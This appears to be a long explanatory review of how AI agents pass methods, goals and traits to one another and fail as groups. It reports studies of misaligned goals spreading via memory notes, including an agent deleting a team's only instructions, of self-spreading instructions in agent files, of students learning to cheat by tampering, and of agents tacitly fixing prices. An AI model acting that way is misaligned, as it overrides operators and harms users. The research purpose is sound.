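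Those ratios exaggerate the effect of the hidden association, because the model rarely named lions to begin with and conversations about random numbers also raised the rate. On average, the first agent named lions 20.2 times as often with the ten selected numbers as with random numbers, and the sixth agent 2.1 times as often. The difference was statistically significant for six of the ten animals at the fourth agent, but for only three at the sixth.

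Weckbecker and colleagues also tested a case closer to a safety problem. They chose one set of numbers that made the first agent more accurate on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, and another that made it less accurate, then passed them along a chain of three agents. On average, accuracy differed between the two sets by 1.0 percentage point in the first agent and 0.4 points in the third. By comparison, an openly misaligned system prompt lowered accuracy from 78.7% to 63.4%. The effect of the numbers is real but small and weakens along the chain, and a number that works on one model may have no effect on another. It changes a preference or the odds of an answer, but there is no sign that any agent acquired a method or began to pursue a goal.

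### How well models judge what peers report

Agents could learn more safely by reading what their peers write if they could tell which peers were reliable. Anthropic measured one part of this ability in August 2026. A listener agent made ten to fifteen decisions about a world it could not see, such as which of two routes to take. It relied on reports from four scripted scouts, who covered overlapping parts of that world. One scout lied at a fixed rate about facts relevant to the decision, and nobody warned the listener that any source might be unreliable.

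Because the scouts' reports overlap, a listener can detect lies. Suppose two honest scouts report a speed of 60 km/h on a route and a liar reports 20. Averaging all three gives about 47, so the listener would wrongly prefer another route where traffic moves at 50. If it has noticed that the liar keeps contradicting two other scouts, it can discard the 20 and choose correctly. Anthropic used both strategies as baselines, trusting every scout in one and excluding the liar in the other as soon as two other scouts had contradicted it.

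Newer models recovered more of the gap between the baselines. In the routing task, Claude Mythos 5 stayed near 85% correct as the liar lied more often, while the Sonnet models fell to as low as 62%. The better models were therefore using some of the contradictions without being told to look for them.

The experiment covers false statements that other reports contradict. The cheat in Vaid's record did pass the test, so an agent that was perfect at spotting such statements would still have accepted it as a working method. General suspicion would not solve the problem either. In another of Anthropic's experiments, groups of four agents had to choose between two options. The evidence they all shared favoured the wrong one, and the decisive facts were spread among individual members. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of other models between 17% and 36%,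 although a single agent with all the facts was almost always right. These agents needed to share more of what they alone knew and give more weight to a lone dissenter.

### Methods in stored records

Developers increasingly give agents a library of *skills*, written procedures that an agent loads when it needs them for a task. *Break It Down, Pass It On* (2026) studies a system in which an agent works through a series of tasks with a shared memory. After each task, or each part of one, the agent writes a skill as a text note or a piece of code, and before the next it searches the memory for anything relevant. *Skill Transfer* (2026) uses a similar record to pass a method from a strong agent to a weaker one. A program edits the skill file, and the weaker agent runs again with the new version while its weights stay frozen. A person can read the edited file, unlike a change to the weights.

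A test in *MUSE-Autoskill* (2026) measured what an agent called Hermes gained from skills that other agents had written:

| Skills available to Hermes | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 37.24% |
| Written by Codex | 37.01% |
| Written by Claude Code | 45.97% |
| Written by people | 48.02% |
| Written by MUSE-Autoskill | 51.90% |

Hermes had no prior contact with any of the libraries' authors, yet the best agent-written library helped it more than the human one. The Codex library gave no benefit, although it drew on the same number of source tasks as MUSE-Autoskill's. An agent can therefore solve a task and still describe its solution in a way that another agent cannot use. The benefit also depends on which agent uses the record. In the robot experiments in *Explore, Execute, Evolve* (2026), skills from a different task saved time for both agents tested, but whether they raised the success rate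 depended on the agent.

These count as methods because the agents used them for tasks their operators had set. They also reach more agents than a conversation could, but without the author's later corrections unless someone updates the file.

### Goals in stored records

Das, Tay and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*, studied what happens when the agent writing a record has a goal its operator does not share. They built 20 scenarios, each with two sessions, and tested 11 models. In the first session, a system prompt made the agent misaligned, but the agent lacked the tool or permission to act. In the second, an agent with a neutral prompt was given an unrelated task, the necessary permission, and access to whatever the first agent had saved to memory.

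In one scenario, an agent's prompt led it to treat a folder of documents as a security risk. It could not delete the folder, so it left a note. A second agent was only supposed to save some code changes, but it read the note, found the folder and deleted it, destroying the team's only copy of its operating instructions.

The later agent carried out the misaligned goal in 58% of runs when the first prompt spelled it out, and in 18% when that prompt described only what the first agent cared about, with no instruction to act or to leave notes. Every model did this in at least one scenario. Goals survived 100 sessions of unrelated work and passed from weaker models to more capable ones. The effect disappeared when the misaligned goal was removed from the first prompt.

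It is less clear whether the second agent *adopted* the goal. In the folder scenario, it may have been trying to protect its operator from a threat described in its own memory. It served the first agent's goal either way, but an agent protecting its operator might have stopped when corrected, while one committed to the goal might have continued. The researchers made the first agents misaligned by prompting, so the rates measure what misaligned agents could pass on, not how often agents become misaligned in the first place.

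A second experiment by Papadopoulos and colleagues followed ideas through longer chains. Agents met in pairs, exchanged messages, and then lost their contexts, so an idea could survive only in their files. One file, called SOUL.md, went into the agent's system prompt at the start of every session. If each meeting passes on an idea with probability p, the number of agents holding it tends to grow when each of them meets more than 1/p others.

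The researchers tested ideas that told agents to do something, such as advertise a cryptocurrency or delete a user's files. Agents that had saved the idea in SOUL.md passed it on in 55% of meetings, so it would spread to a growing number of agents if each met about two others. Agents that had saved it elsewhere passed it on in 17% of meetings, so each would have to meet about six. In most of the failed cases, the agent didn't bring the idea up, because a note in an ordinary file no longer shaped its instructions after a restart.

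The content could also change as it spread. One chain began with a message about agents' dependence on the American technology industry. Several meetings later, the agents were telling each other about their dependence on the Linux operating system. The ideas that lasted best contained instructions to copy the text word for word.

Several things slowed or stopped the spread. Adding a short warning about self-spreading ideas to an agent's SOUL.md made the agent almost immune, even when the researchers searched for messages that could overcome the warning. Some warned agents also persuaded infected ones to remove the idea. Agents with their own tasks passed ideas on less often, mainly because they got distracted. On a simulated social network, where other posts diluted the message and agents trusted it less, the same search found nothing that spread. One idea then spread moderately with the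 help of an installation script that overwrote SOUL.md directly, which is closer to an ordinary computer virus than to persuasion.

Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that the risk is real but currently limited. Anderson, writing for the Cooperative AI Foundation, agrees that the spread they found is easy to prevent, but suggests this may be partly because the ideas that would arise among real agents are hard to simulate. For instance, the exploits shared during the Hugging Face incident were immediately useful to agents stuck on their tasks, whereas an advertisement for a cryptocurrency would not help them.

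### Traits that pass through training data

In *distillation*, a developer trains a student model to reproduce the outputs of a teacher model, often to get a cheaper system. This is imitation learning as defined earlier, since the developer selects the demonstrations. In *subliminal learning*, the student also picks up a trait of the teacher that the demonstrations do not appear to contain.

Alex Cloud and colleagues first reported in 2025 that a language model can pick up another model's traits from seemingly unrelated data. Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) summarises their main experiment. The researchers prompted a "teacher" model, GPT-4.1, to have a favourite animal or tree, had it produce sequences of numbers, and trained a "student" model on the numbers alone. The student then named the teacher's favourite over 60% of the time,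 compared with 12% for a student whose teacher had no favourite. Numbers from a misaligned teacher led another student to produce harmful answers, even after the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations.

A simplified calculation shows how this is possible for a teacher that acquired its trait through training. Suppose teacher and student began with the same weights, and training moved the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. On a prompt x about numbers, their outputs now differ by roughly JₓΔ, where the matrix Jₓ describes how outputs on x respond to small changes in the weights. One training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student by ηJₓᵀJₓΔ, where η is the learning rate. The overlap between this step and the teacher's own change is

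Δ · (ηJₓᵀJₓΔ) = η|JₓΔ|² ≥ 0

The overlap is never negative, whatever the prompt is about. If Δ is the change that made the teacher prefer owls, training the student to match the teacher's numbers can also move the student toward preferring owls.

The calculation relies on shared starting weights, and Cloud and colleagues found transfer mainly when teacher and student were the same model. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested this condition on small models called Pythia. They counted how many students ended up with a stronger preference for the target animal than any student in a control group, and by how much such students exceeded their matched controls:

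| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among them (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |

Even the last row is well above chance, so transfer does not require a shared starting point, but the effect is typically slight without one. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often followed long training that also damaged the student's language ability. In these models, much of the signal was in how often each number appeared. Random sequences with the teacher's number frequencies retained 40% to 92% of the transfer.

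Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute it to LoRA, a lightweight training method that leaves the original weights unchanged and adds small adjustable matrices. In their tests, the effect vanished when they trained all the weights. Tang and colleagues did find transfer when training all the weights of a Pythia model, so the earlier paper's title is too strong, but its evidence that the effect is fragile still stands. One student model named the wolf in 50.4% of answers under the system prompt used in its training, but in only 12.9% with no system prompt, not far above the untrained model's 8.9%.

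Some traits do not transfer. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) compares subliminal learning with *steering*, in which researchers add a fixed vector to a model's internal activity as it runs. Preferences that steering could not produce, such as those for raccoons and frogs, did not pass to students either.

Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, tested whether abilities can pass between models through unrelated text, as favourite animals can. They trained a teacher to count letters in lists of words, which raised its accuracy to 95.2%, and had it answer 11,000 unrelated requests. A student trained on those answers improved at counting from 27.3% to 59.8%. Written instructions for counting step by step raised the original model only to 29.8%, so the student's improvement would be hard to produce with instructions alone. A student built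 on a different base model did not improve. On a harder task, predicting the outputs of a random mathematical function, the student learned from the teacher's text to give answers in the right format. Its predictions improved only when its training also included the probabilities the teacher assigned to each possible next word.

In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues steered a teacher to cheat at a chess game that it could win only by tampering with the program. Students trained on number sequences from this teacher tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. Each student played only 64 games, but all three cheated at least half the time, and students of teachers not steered to cheat showed no such increase. The students had already been told to win, so they picked up a willingness to use a forbidden method rather than a new goal. Dubiński and colleagues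 chose such tasks because hidden goals, like a secret loyalty to one person, are difficult to create and measure reliably. It is still unknown whether goals of that kind can pass through unrelated data.

### Rewarding what an agent learned from a peer

Training can also give an agent a lasting tendency to do something it first read in a peer's message. If an agent follows a peer's suggestion and earns a high reward, the policy-gradient rule described earlier makes the same action more likely in similar contexts. Those contexts include the peer's message, so training may strengthen the particular method or a general habit of following peers' suggestions.

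There is little public evidence on how language-model agents pick up methods and goals from one another. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation, OpenAI believes that training agents to work under a coordinating agent was an important reason they deferred to other agents. This is OpenAI's judgement about its own models, and no published experiment compares otherwise identical agents with and without such training. If OpenAI is right, an agent rewarded for following a coordinator would also be more likely to follow messages from agents that nobody had put in charge.

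## How copying changes the behaviour of a group

When agents learn from one another, each agent's choice becomes evidence for later agents. Even if each agent is right to take that evidence seriously, the group can still ignore most of what its members know.

### Information cascades

Suppose delivery robots join the warehouse one at a time, and each must choose the aisle or the detour. One route is better for all of them, and at the outset each route is equally likely to be the better one. Each robot makes its own short survey, which points to the better route with probability 0.7. It also sees which routes the earlier robots chose, but not their survey results. It takes the route that is more likely to be better, and tosses a coin if both are equally likely. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) analyses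 this situation for people deciding whether to adopt a new behaviour.

Say the detour is in fact better. The first robot has only its survey to go on. The second can infer the first robot's survey from its choice. If its own survey agrees, it follows. If not, the two surveys cancel out and it tosses a coin. Both robots can therefore end up in the aisle in two ways:

- Both surveys are wrong: 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09
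- The first survey is wrong, the second is right, and the coin favours the aisle: 0.3 × 0.7 × ½ = 0.105

The third robot sees that both earlier robots chose the aisle. The probability of this is 0.595 if the aisle is better and 0.195 if the detour is better, so the two choices favour the aisle by about 3 to 1. If the third robot's own survey favours the detour, that counts 7 to 3 the other way, but the aisle still has a 57% chance of being better. The third robot therefore takes the aisle whatever its survey found. Its choice gives the fourth robot no new information, so the fourth does the same. From then on, every robot copies the earlier ones and ignores its own evidence, which is called an *information cascade*.

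With probability 0.21, the first two robots choose different routes. Their choices cancel out, and the third robot starts afresh. The probability that the group eventually settles on the worse route is therefore

0.195 + 0.21 × 0.195 + 0.21² × 0.195 + … = 0.195 / (1 − 0.21) ≈ 0.247

A robot that ignored all the others would be wrong 30% of the time, so copying helps the later robots a little. But they could do far better by sharing their surveys. The majority of 25 surveys would be wrong less than 2% of the time, and the majority of 101 about once in 80,000 times.

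*A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) gives a starker example, in which a hundred people choose in turn between two restaurants, A and B. General opinion favours A by 51% to 49%, and each person also has a private tip, all of equal quality. Ninety-nine of the tips favour B, but the person with the only tip for A chooses first. The second person's tip cancels the first, so she follows general opinion and also goes to A. She would have chosen A whatever her tip, so the third person learns nothing from her choice and faces the same decision she did. The same is true of everyone after, and all hundred end up at A. If the second person had followed her own tip, the third would have gone to B, and so would everyone after.

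Her decision was reasonable for her, but it deprived the other 98 of her information. Banerjee concludes that a group may do better if its first few members cannot see what the others chose. If the first eleven robots in the warehouse relied on their surveys alone, a majority of them would pick the worse route in only about 8% of groups. Later robots could then draw on eleven surveys instead of one or two. However, the early robots would lose whatever they would have gained by seeing one another's choices.

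A cascade is also easy to break. A hundred robots in the aisle are no better evidence than the first two, because the other 98 would have gone there whatever their own surveys showed. A newcomer whose survey was right 80% of the time would be rational to ignore all of them if its survey favoured the detour. If the warehouse operator published one more ordinary survey in favour of the detour, the next robot would go back to using its own survey. Bikhchandani and colleagues use this fragility to explain why fashions that everybody follows can suddenly reverse.

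### Why cheap copying may not raise average success

In the cascade model, agents get their own evidence without spending time or risking failure, but real agents often have to do one or the other, and copying lets them avoid this. In *Does Biology Constrain Culture?*, Rogers (1988) examined how such copying affects a population in a changing environment.

Each individual in the model can either learn the right behaviour for present conditions, which lowers its score by c, or copy a random member of the previous generation, which doesn't lower its score. Conditions change between generations with probability u, and after a change the old behaviour is as likely to be wrong as right. If knowing the right behaviour is worth 1 and guessing is worth 0, individuals that learn for themselves score 1 − c.

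A copier may get its behaviour from another copier, so the original discovery can be many generations old. If a share p of the population copies, the discovery is t generations old with probability pᵗ⁻¹(1 − p), and conditions have stayed the same since then with probability (1 − u)ᵗ. Adding this up over all ages gives

value of copying = (1 − p)(1 − u) / (1 − p(1 − u))

With a learning cost of 0.3 and a 10% chance of change, the values are:

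| Share that copies | Value to a copier | Value to an independent learner | Population average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 25% | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| 50% | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| 74% | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 90% | 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.50 |

Natural selection increases the number of copiers as long as copying works better than learning. The increase stops when copiers make up 74% of the population. The average is then 0.70, the same as if nobody could copy. The population would do better with fewer copiers, but each individual does better by copying until the share reaches 74%.

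*Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction* (Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky, 2025) added an AI system to a similar simulation. The system learned from the whole population at once, and anyone could consult it without penalty. In the long run, about 58% of the simulated people had the right behaviour, with or without the system. *Rogers' Paradox Recast and Resolved* (Rendell, Fogarty and Laland, 2009) simulated 6,400 individuals on a grid and found that local copying could spread even while it lowered average success below that of a population without copying.

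Rogers' copiers copy blindly. One reply is that real learners are more selective. Rendell and colleagues tested two selective strategies. *Critical* learners copy first and investigate only if the copied behaviour fails, while *conditional* learners investigate first and copy only if that fails. Both strategies can raise the average. Suppose everyone in the example above were a critical learner and could check a copied behaviour for free. Copying would fail only 5% of the time, because the old behaviour stays right after half of all changes, and the average would be 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.7 = 0.985. But Rendell and colleagues found conditions in which blind copiers displaced both kinds of selective learner.

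Another reply is that learners can improve what they copy. The Leakey Foundation's *Culture the engine of human adaptation* gives the example of a hunting bow. A small random change to its length or taper has about an even chance of making it better, unless the design is already the best possible. Someone who copies a good bow can therefore improve it by trial and error, and the next person can start from the improved version. Cook and colleagues trained successive generations of agents that benefited from their predecessors in a similar way.

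Both replies rely on an agent being able to tell whether a behaviour works. A critical learner would have accepted the forbidden code in Vaid's experiments because the code passed the test.

### How far a behaviour spreads

Whether a new behaviour dies out or takes over a group depends on how many others adopt it from each adopter:

new adopters per adopter = agents reached × chance of noticing × chance of adopting

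Suppose each agent that adopts a new method sends it to eight others. Half of them read the message, and a fifth of those adopt the method, so each adopter produces an average of 8 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.8 new adopters. When this number is below 1, the chain tends to die out. Here it reaches an average of 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5 agents, including the first. If all eight read the message, the number doubles to 1.6, and the tenth round of copying adds about 110 adopters. Growth slows when many of the agents reached have already adopted the method. Papadopoulos and colleagues used the same threshold for ideas passed on in pairs, with the number of meetings in place of the number of agents reached.

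An agent's chance of adopting a behaviour usually depends on how many others it has seen adopt it. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, measured this for agents running Mistral 7B, a small open model. They told an agent how many of the accounts it followed had shared a political post, asked whether it would share the post too, and repeated each question 200 times. When one of three accounts had shared a post supporting gun ownership, the agent shared it 82% of the time. The figure was at most 23% for two posts about migration and one about defunding the police.

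In a network where every agent has three contacts, an agent that has just picked up a post from one of them can pass it to the other two. Each new sharer of the gun post therefore produces an average of 2 × 1 × 0.82 = 1.64 more, compared with at most 0.46 for the other posts. Baumann and Starnini found a similar contrast when they simulated 1,000 agents on a sparse network with varying numbers of contacts. The gun post reached 73% of the agents when 1.6% shared it at the start, while the reach of the other posts grew only gradually with the number of initial sharers.

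The simple formula doesn't account for posts that spread through repeated exposure. An agent that doesn't share a post when one contact shares it may do so after a third or fourth contact does. On a better-connected network, all four posts could reach at least half the agents if enough agents shared them at the start. The proportion needed ranged from about 6% for the gun post to 21% for the post that was hardest to spread.

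Agents with more contacts were also more likely to share a post, even when the same proportion of their contacts had shared it. An agent shared a post at most 1% of the time when 2 of its 10 contacts had done so, but between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post, when 20 of 100 had. A developer who tested an agent only among a few others could therefore badly underestimate how readily it would copy in a large group.

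### A record that everyone can read

A shared record, such as the message board of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, can change every term in the formula. An entry reaches every agent that reads the record, including those that start work later. If the eight recipients in the example become 200 potential readers, each adopter still produces 200 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 2 more adopters even if the chance of noticing falls from one in two to one in twenty. A record can also raise the chance of adopting by showing how many others have done so.

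A shared record also makes the whole group's outcome depend on its earliest entries. If ten separate teams of robots chose their routes as described earlier, two or three teams would typically settle on the worse route, and the operator could compare them with the rest. If all ten shared a record of choices, there would be a 25% chance that every team settled on the worse route.

In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) tested how such a record affected 13 language models. Each agent in turn chose four of 48 newly generated songs by title, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. For each model, one large group worked without any information about the others. Sixteen separate groups of 720 agents could see how often earlier agents had recommended each song, and in eight of these groups the most recommended songs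 also appeared at the top of the list.

Groups of the same model produced almost the same results every time without the counts, but different favourites with them. For all 13 models, when the list put popular songs first, the first 30 agents' recommendations predicted a song's later success better than its appeal in the independent group did. Models with higher scores on a general capability index were less susceptible.

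This cascade differs from the one in the warehouse, where every robot had evidence about both routes. Here, each agent read only the four songs it had picked, partly based on the counts, so agents might never read a good song that had no early recommendations. When the researchers let agents read 12 songs instead of four, the groups' results stayed closer to the independent results.

Hashemi and colleagues compared their results with a 2006 experiment in which people downloaded unfamiliar songs. In 15 of the 16 groups that could see download counts, the song ranking moved closer to that of people choosing independently in the second half of the experiment. The agents' rankings did not consistently correct themselves in this way. The comparison is rough, because the people listened to real songs and could sample as many as they liked. The agents also had no incentive to be accurate, and they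 might rely less on the counts if they were penalised for mistakes.

A record's effect also depends on what it contains. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that if individuals can see one another's evidence as well as their choices, new evidence keeps accumulating and eventually corrects a mistake. A log of travel times would therefore be more useful to the robots than a log of routes taken.

*AgentGarten* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents kept a fuller record of this kind. Two agents drove cars that had to swap ends of a bridge wide enough for only one. After each round, the agents wrote down what they had tried, what they had observed, what they still doubted and what to test next. New agents read these notes before the following round. The time both cars needed to cross fell from 71 seconds to 41 over four rounds. Each round was run only once, so this is weak evidence that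 agents can use a shared record to coordinate better.

### Conventions and the minorities that overturn them

Sometimes agents copy because doing the same as others is useful in itself. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, studied how groups of language-model agents settle on a convention. They paired agents at random and had each agent choose one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 otherwise. Each agent had a record of its last five meetings but no information that it belonged to a larger group.

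Groups of 24 agents and groups of 200 both came to use a single letter. With three of the four models tested, the groups of 24 did so within about 15 rounds. In their early meetings, the agents generally kept a letter after a match and switched after a mismatch. In one version with only the letters Q and M, agents running Llama 3.1 kept their letter after 99.4% of matches and switched after 97.3% of mismatches.

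The groups favoured some letters over others, although any letter would have served equally well. In the two-letter version, Llama 3.1 agents with no history chose M 50.8% of the time, which is indistinguishable from an even split, so testing a single agent without a history would not have revealed the bias. The preference appeared only after agents had met others. An agent that had played M and then Q, and whose partners had played the other letter both times, chose M next in 85% of cases. An agent that had played Q and then M, also without a match, chose Q next in only 45%. By the third meeting, M had a clear lead, and further meetings strengthened it.

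Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always used the other letter, to see how many it would take to overturn an established convention. In earlier experiments with people, the figure was about 25% of the group. For the language models, it ranged from 2%, or one agent in a group of 48, to 67%. It took more of these agents to overturn a convention when the group tended to favour the established letter. One model's groups abandoned the less favoured letter even when no such agents were added.

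In principle, conventions should be more robust than cascades, because an agent that breaks a convention loses points however good its evidence is. These results suggest that complete agreement can still be fragile. However, the agents had no reason to prefer one letter over another, and each group ran on a single model. The results might differ for a convention with practical consequences.

### Private facts and public prices

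In a cascade, agents cannot see one another's evidence. Groups can also fail when their members are free to share what they know. Most groups failed this way in Anthropic's experiment, where the decisive facts were spread among four agents.

Suppose four agents all know the same three facts in favour of option A, and each also knows one fact in favour of option B that the others don't. If all the facts count equally, each agent will support A because it sees three reasons for A and only one for B, even though the group has four reasons for B. If the discussion begins with each agent stating its preference, every member hears three others agree with it. In research on people, members of such groups often fail to mention what only they know, or drop it once a consensus has formed, and Anthropic's results match this pattern.

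In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents coordinated when they were supposed to compete. Between three and eight agents sold goods that they had all bought at a wholesale price of 10, and each tried to maximise its own profit. When they could send one another private messages, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public listings board.

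Copying can keep prices high because it removes the reward for undercutting. Suppose three sellers each sell ten items per round at a price of 15. Each item costs them 10, so each seller earns a profit of 50. If one cuts its price to 14 and takes all 30 sales, it earns 120 in that round. But if the others match the cut in the next round, each seller earns 40 per round from then on. Compared with keeping its price at 15, the first seller gains 70 once and loses 10 in every later round, and it gains less the sooner its rivals copy it.

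This result does not show whether the agents intended to keep prices high. Anthropic also does not report a version of the experiment without the board, so some of the agreement may have come from identical models calculating the same price. Huang, Jiang and colleagues, in *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, also found that groups of agents frequently conformed or coordinated in ways that resembled collusion, without being told to. Safeguards on individual agents were not enough to prevent this.

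### Agents that act alike without copying

Agents running on the same model often make the same choice because they respond to the same situation in the same way. When Anthropic started 30 agents at the same time on a project to build a game, 18 named their code branch "mvp-game-loop". In a writing exercise with no set subject, several agents in separate runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". They could not have copied the title, because agents in different runs could not read one another's work.

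Repeating an experiment with fresh groups can help show whether agents agree because they copy one another or because they are alike. When agents copy, the result depends on what the first few happen to do, so different groups may settle on different choices, whereas agents that are merely alike tend to make the same choice in every group. In the song experiment, groups that could see the counts diverged, while independent agents gave nearly the same overall results each time. Both causes can also act together, as they did when Ashery's groups settled on different letters but chose some more often than others.

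Errors that spread by copying and errors caused by similarity need different remedies. Hiding the early choices protects a group from a cascade only if its members make different mistakes. If eleven robots run the same model and misread the building in the same way, their surveys give no more information than one, and the majority will be wrong 30% of the time instead of 8%. Hammond and colleagues therefore list failures caused by similarity separately from errors that spread from agent to agent.

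When agents cause problems by acting alike, more communication may help. In another Anthropic experiment, agents had to submit jobs to a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They set up programs that tried to get their jobs accepted 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs. Anthropic suggests that a forum where agents could agree on common rules might prevent this, though that would depend on the agents' instructions and willingness to cooperate.

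### Rivals that adapt to each other

Agents can also change one another's behaviour by competing. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, trained agents at OpenAI to play hide-and-seek in a simulated space with movable boxes and ramps. The hiders earned a point at each step when all of them were out of sight and lost one otherwise, and the seekers earned the opposite. Neither side received a reward for using the objects. Over hundreds of millions of games, the two teams developed a series of strategies:

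| Approximate number of games | New strategy |
|---|---|
| Start of training | Seekers chase, and hiders run away |
| 25 million | Hiders build shelters from boxes and lock them in place |
| 100 million | Seekers use ramps to climb into the shelters |
| 110 million | Hiders move the ramps far away and lock them |
| 380 million | Seekers climb from a locked ramp onto a box and ride it to the shelter |
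| Later | Hiders lock every box before building |

Once the hiders had shelters, chasing no longer earned the seekers enough reward, so training reinforced whatever else worked. The seekers learned to use ramps in this way, not by watching hiders use them. Copying tends to make agents more alike, but here each team's new strategy changed the problem the other had to solve and led it to do something different.

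Agents on the same team did not need to copy one another either. In the main experiments, all the agents used the same policy network, so anything one hider learned was immediately available to the rest. When Baker and colleagues gave each agent its own parameters, all six stages still appeared, but training took more games.

The researchers had expected the contest to end when the hiders locked the ramps away, but the seekers learned through training to ride on boxes, without having seen any other agent do it. They could do this because the simulation let an agent push itself along even while standing on the box it was holding.

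*AgentGarten* repeated the game with one hider and one seeker, both built on a pretrained model that could write notes after every round of five games. The hiders were building shelters by round 4, and the seekers were using ramps by round 10. Each side could use only its own notes and observations, so these agents were also adapting to a rival. They learned in far fewer games than the 2019 agents, but they started with general knowledge of walls and ramps, and their training data may have included descriptions of the original experiment.

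## Why agents that each meet their specification can fail together

A group can fail even when none of its members changes. For example, the two agents in adjoining rooms blocked each other at the doorway. Altmann and colleagues, who ran that experiment, formally identify the point at which such a failure enters a design.

### Comparing two verdicts

Altmann and colleagues treat a specification F as a test with two possible results, true and false. Each agent i has a policy πᵢ, and the *joint policy* π is what all N agents do when they run together:

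π = π₁ ⊗ π₂ ⊗ … ⊗ π_N

The symbol ⊗ means combining components into one system, including whatever happens when the agents meet. A property of the system is emergent if

F(π) ≠ F(π₁) ∧ F(π₂) ∧ … ∧ F(π_N)

where ∧ means "and". The right-hand side is true only if every agent passes alone.

Suppose the specification is that every parcel arrives within 30 steps. Robots A and B each meet it when working alone, but together they jam and fail to meet it, so the failure is emergent. The dropped parcels described earlier were not an emergent failure, because ten robots that each drop at most one parcel in a hundred normally meet the same standard as a group.

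A group can also pass a test that its members fail, as when two robots together lift a crate that neither can lift alone. Only the reverse case, in which the members pass and the group fails, is a safety problem, and Altmann and colleagues later use "emergence" mainly for that case. Their test is pass-or-fail, so one late parcel counts the same as a permanent jam.

### Where the gap comes from

The designer starts with a specification, F\*, for the whole system. Training each agent directly on F\* is usually impractical, partly because the agents see only part of their surroundings. The designer can also simulate what a set of individual actions leads to, but it is much harder to work backwards from a desired joint result to the right action for each agent.

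The designer therefore approximates F\* with local specifications F̂₁, F̂₂, …, F̂_N, usually by choosing what each agent observes and what it is rewarded for. "All parcels arrive promptly" becomes "A delivers promptly" and "B delivers promptly", with no requirement to keep the aisle clear. Training adds another approximation, because a learned policy typically meets its local specification only most of the time or under certain conditions.

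Better training reduces only the errors from learning. If ten agents each meet their local specifications in 99% of runs, and their failures are independent, all ten do so in about 90% of runs. Raising each agent to 99.9% raises the group to about 99%. But two perfectly trained robots would still jam, because they were never taught the rule about the aisle. Altmann and colleagues attribute emergent failures mainly to the loss of such rules when the designer splits the specification. They assume that F\* is correct, although designers may also fail to write down what they want.

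### The coin task and the two rooms

Altmann and colleagues tested this account in two small grid worlds. Some agents were planners that calculated a route from a map, and others learned by reinforcement learning. A learning agent observed its own two coordinates and those of the nearest target. The rewards were again −1 per step and 50 per target. They prepared each agent separately and then ran the two together.

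In the coin task, two agents had to collect all the coins on a quarter circle in as few steps as possible. The left-hand agent was equally far from the coins at either end. In an example with five coins, it headed for the bottom right one, but the other agent was four steps closer and got there first. The left-hand agent then chased the next coin and the one after that, always arriving too late. The other agent collected all five coins in 20 steps.

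The repair for the learning agents changed what they observed. If another agent stood on the path to a coin, the coin appeared farther away by the distance to that agent. This added four steps to the apparent distance of the bottom right coin, so the left-hand agent went up instead and collected two coins while the other collected three. For the planners, the researchers changed the cost of a step from 1 to 0.55 + 0.05y, where y is the row, which gave the upper route a slightly lower total cost. They then tried 20 random layouts with two to twelve coins. Without the repairs, both kinds of agent showed the problem in 15 of them, and the repairs reduced the average number of steps by at least four.

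In the two-room task, the researchers broke the deadlock by giving the left-hand learning agent an extra target to visit first, which delayed it by two steps. Both agents then reached their targets in an average of 13 steps. The planners received a more complicated cost map that sent one of them around the centre of a room, and they needed 16.8 steps.

These results show that a small change to a local specification can remove a group failure. However, the researchers designed each repair after seeing the failure, and they controlled both agents. Two competing manufacturers would have neither advantage. In the two-room task, the repaired agent would score lower when tested alone, because its detour loses 2 points and gains nothing when the other room is empty. The coin repair can also fail if two paths cross just before a coin, and the two-room repair succeeded in only six of ten training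 runs.

### Which kinds of emergence are predictable

Fromm's *Types and Forms of Emergence* classifies emergence by the feedback between a system and its parts. The examples below come from Fromm and Altmann and colleagues.

| Type | Feedback from the whole to its parts | Example | Predictability |
|---|---|---|---|
| I. Nominal | None | A clock showing the time | Predictable |
| II. Weak | Simple, either reinforcing or dampening | Ants foraging, or a market bubble | Predictable in principle, though not in every detail |
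| III. Multiple | Many loops, often with learning and adaptation | Cooperation developing in repeated social games | Chaotic or not predictable |
| IV. Strong | Several levels and an enormous number of possible states | The origin of life or of culture | Not predictable even in principle |

Altmann and colleagues place their work under type III. The jam at the doorway fits poorly there, because it was easy to predict and neither agent learned anything during the joint run. Type III better describes a warehouse where robots keep learning from one another, so each change in one robot's behaviour alters what the others learn next.

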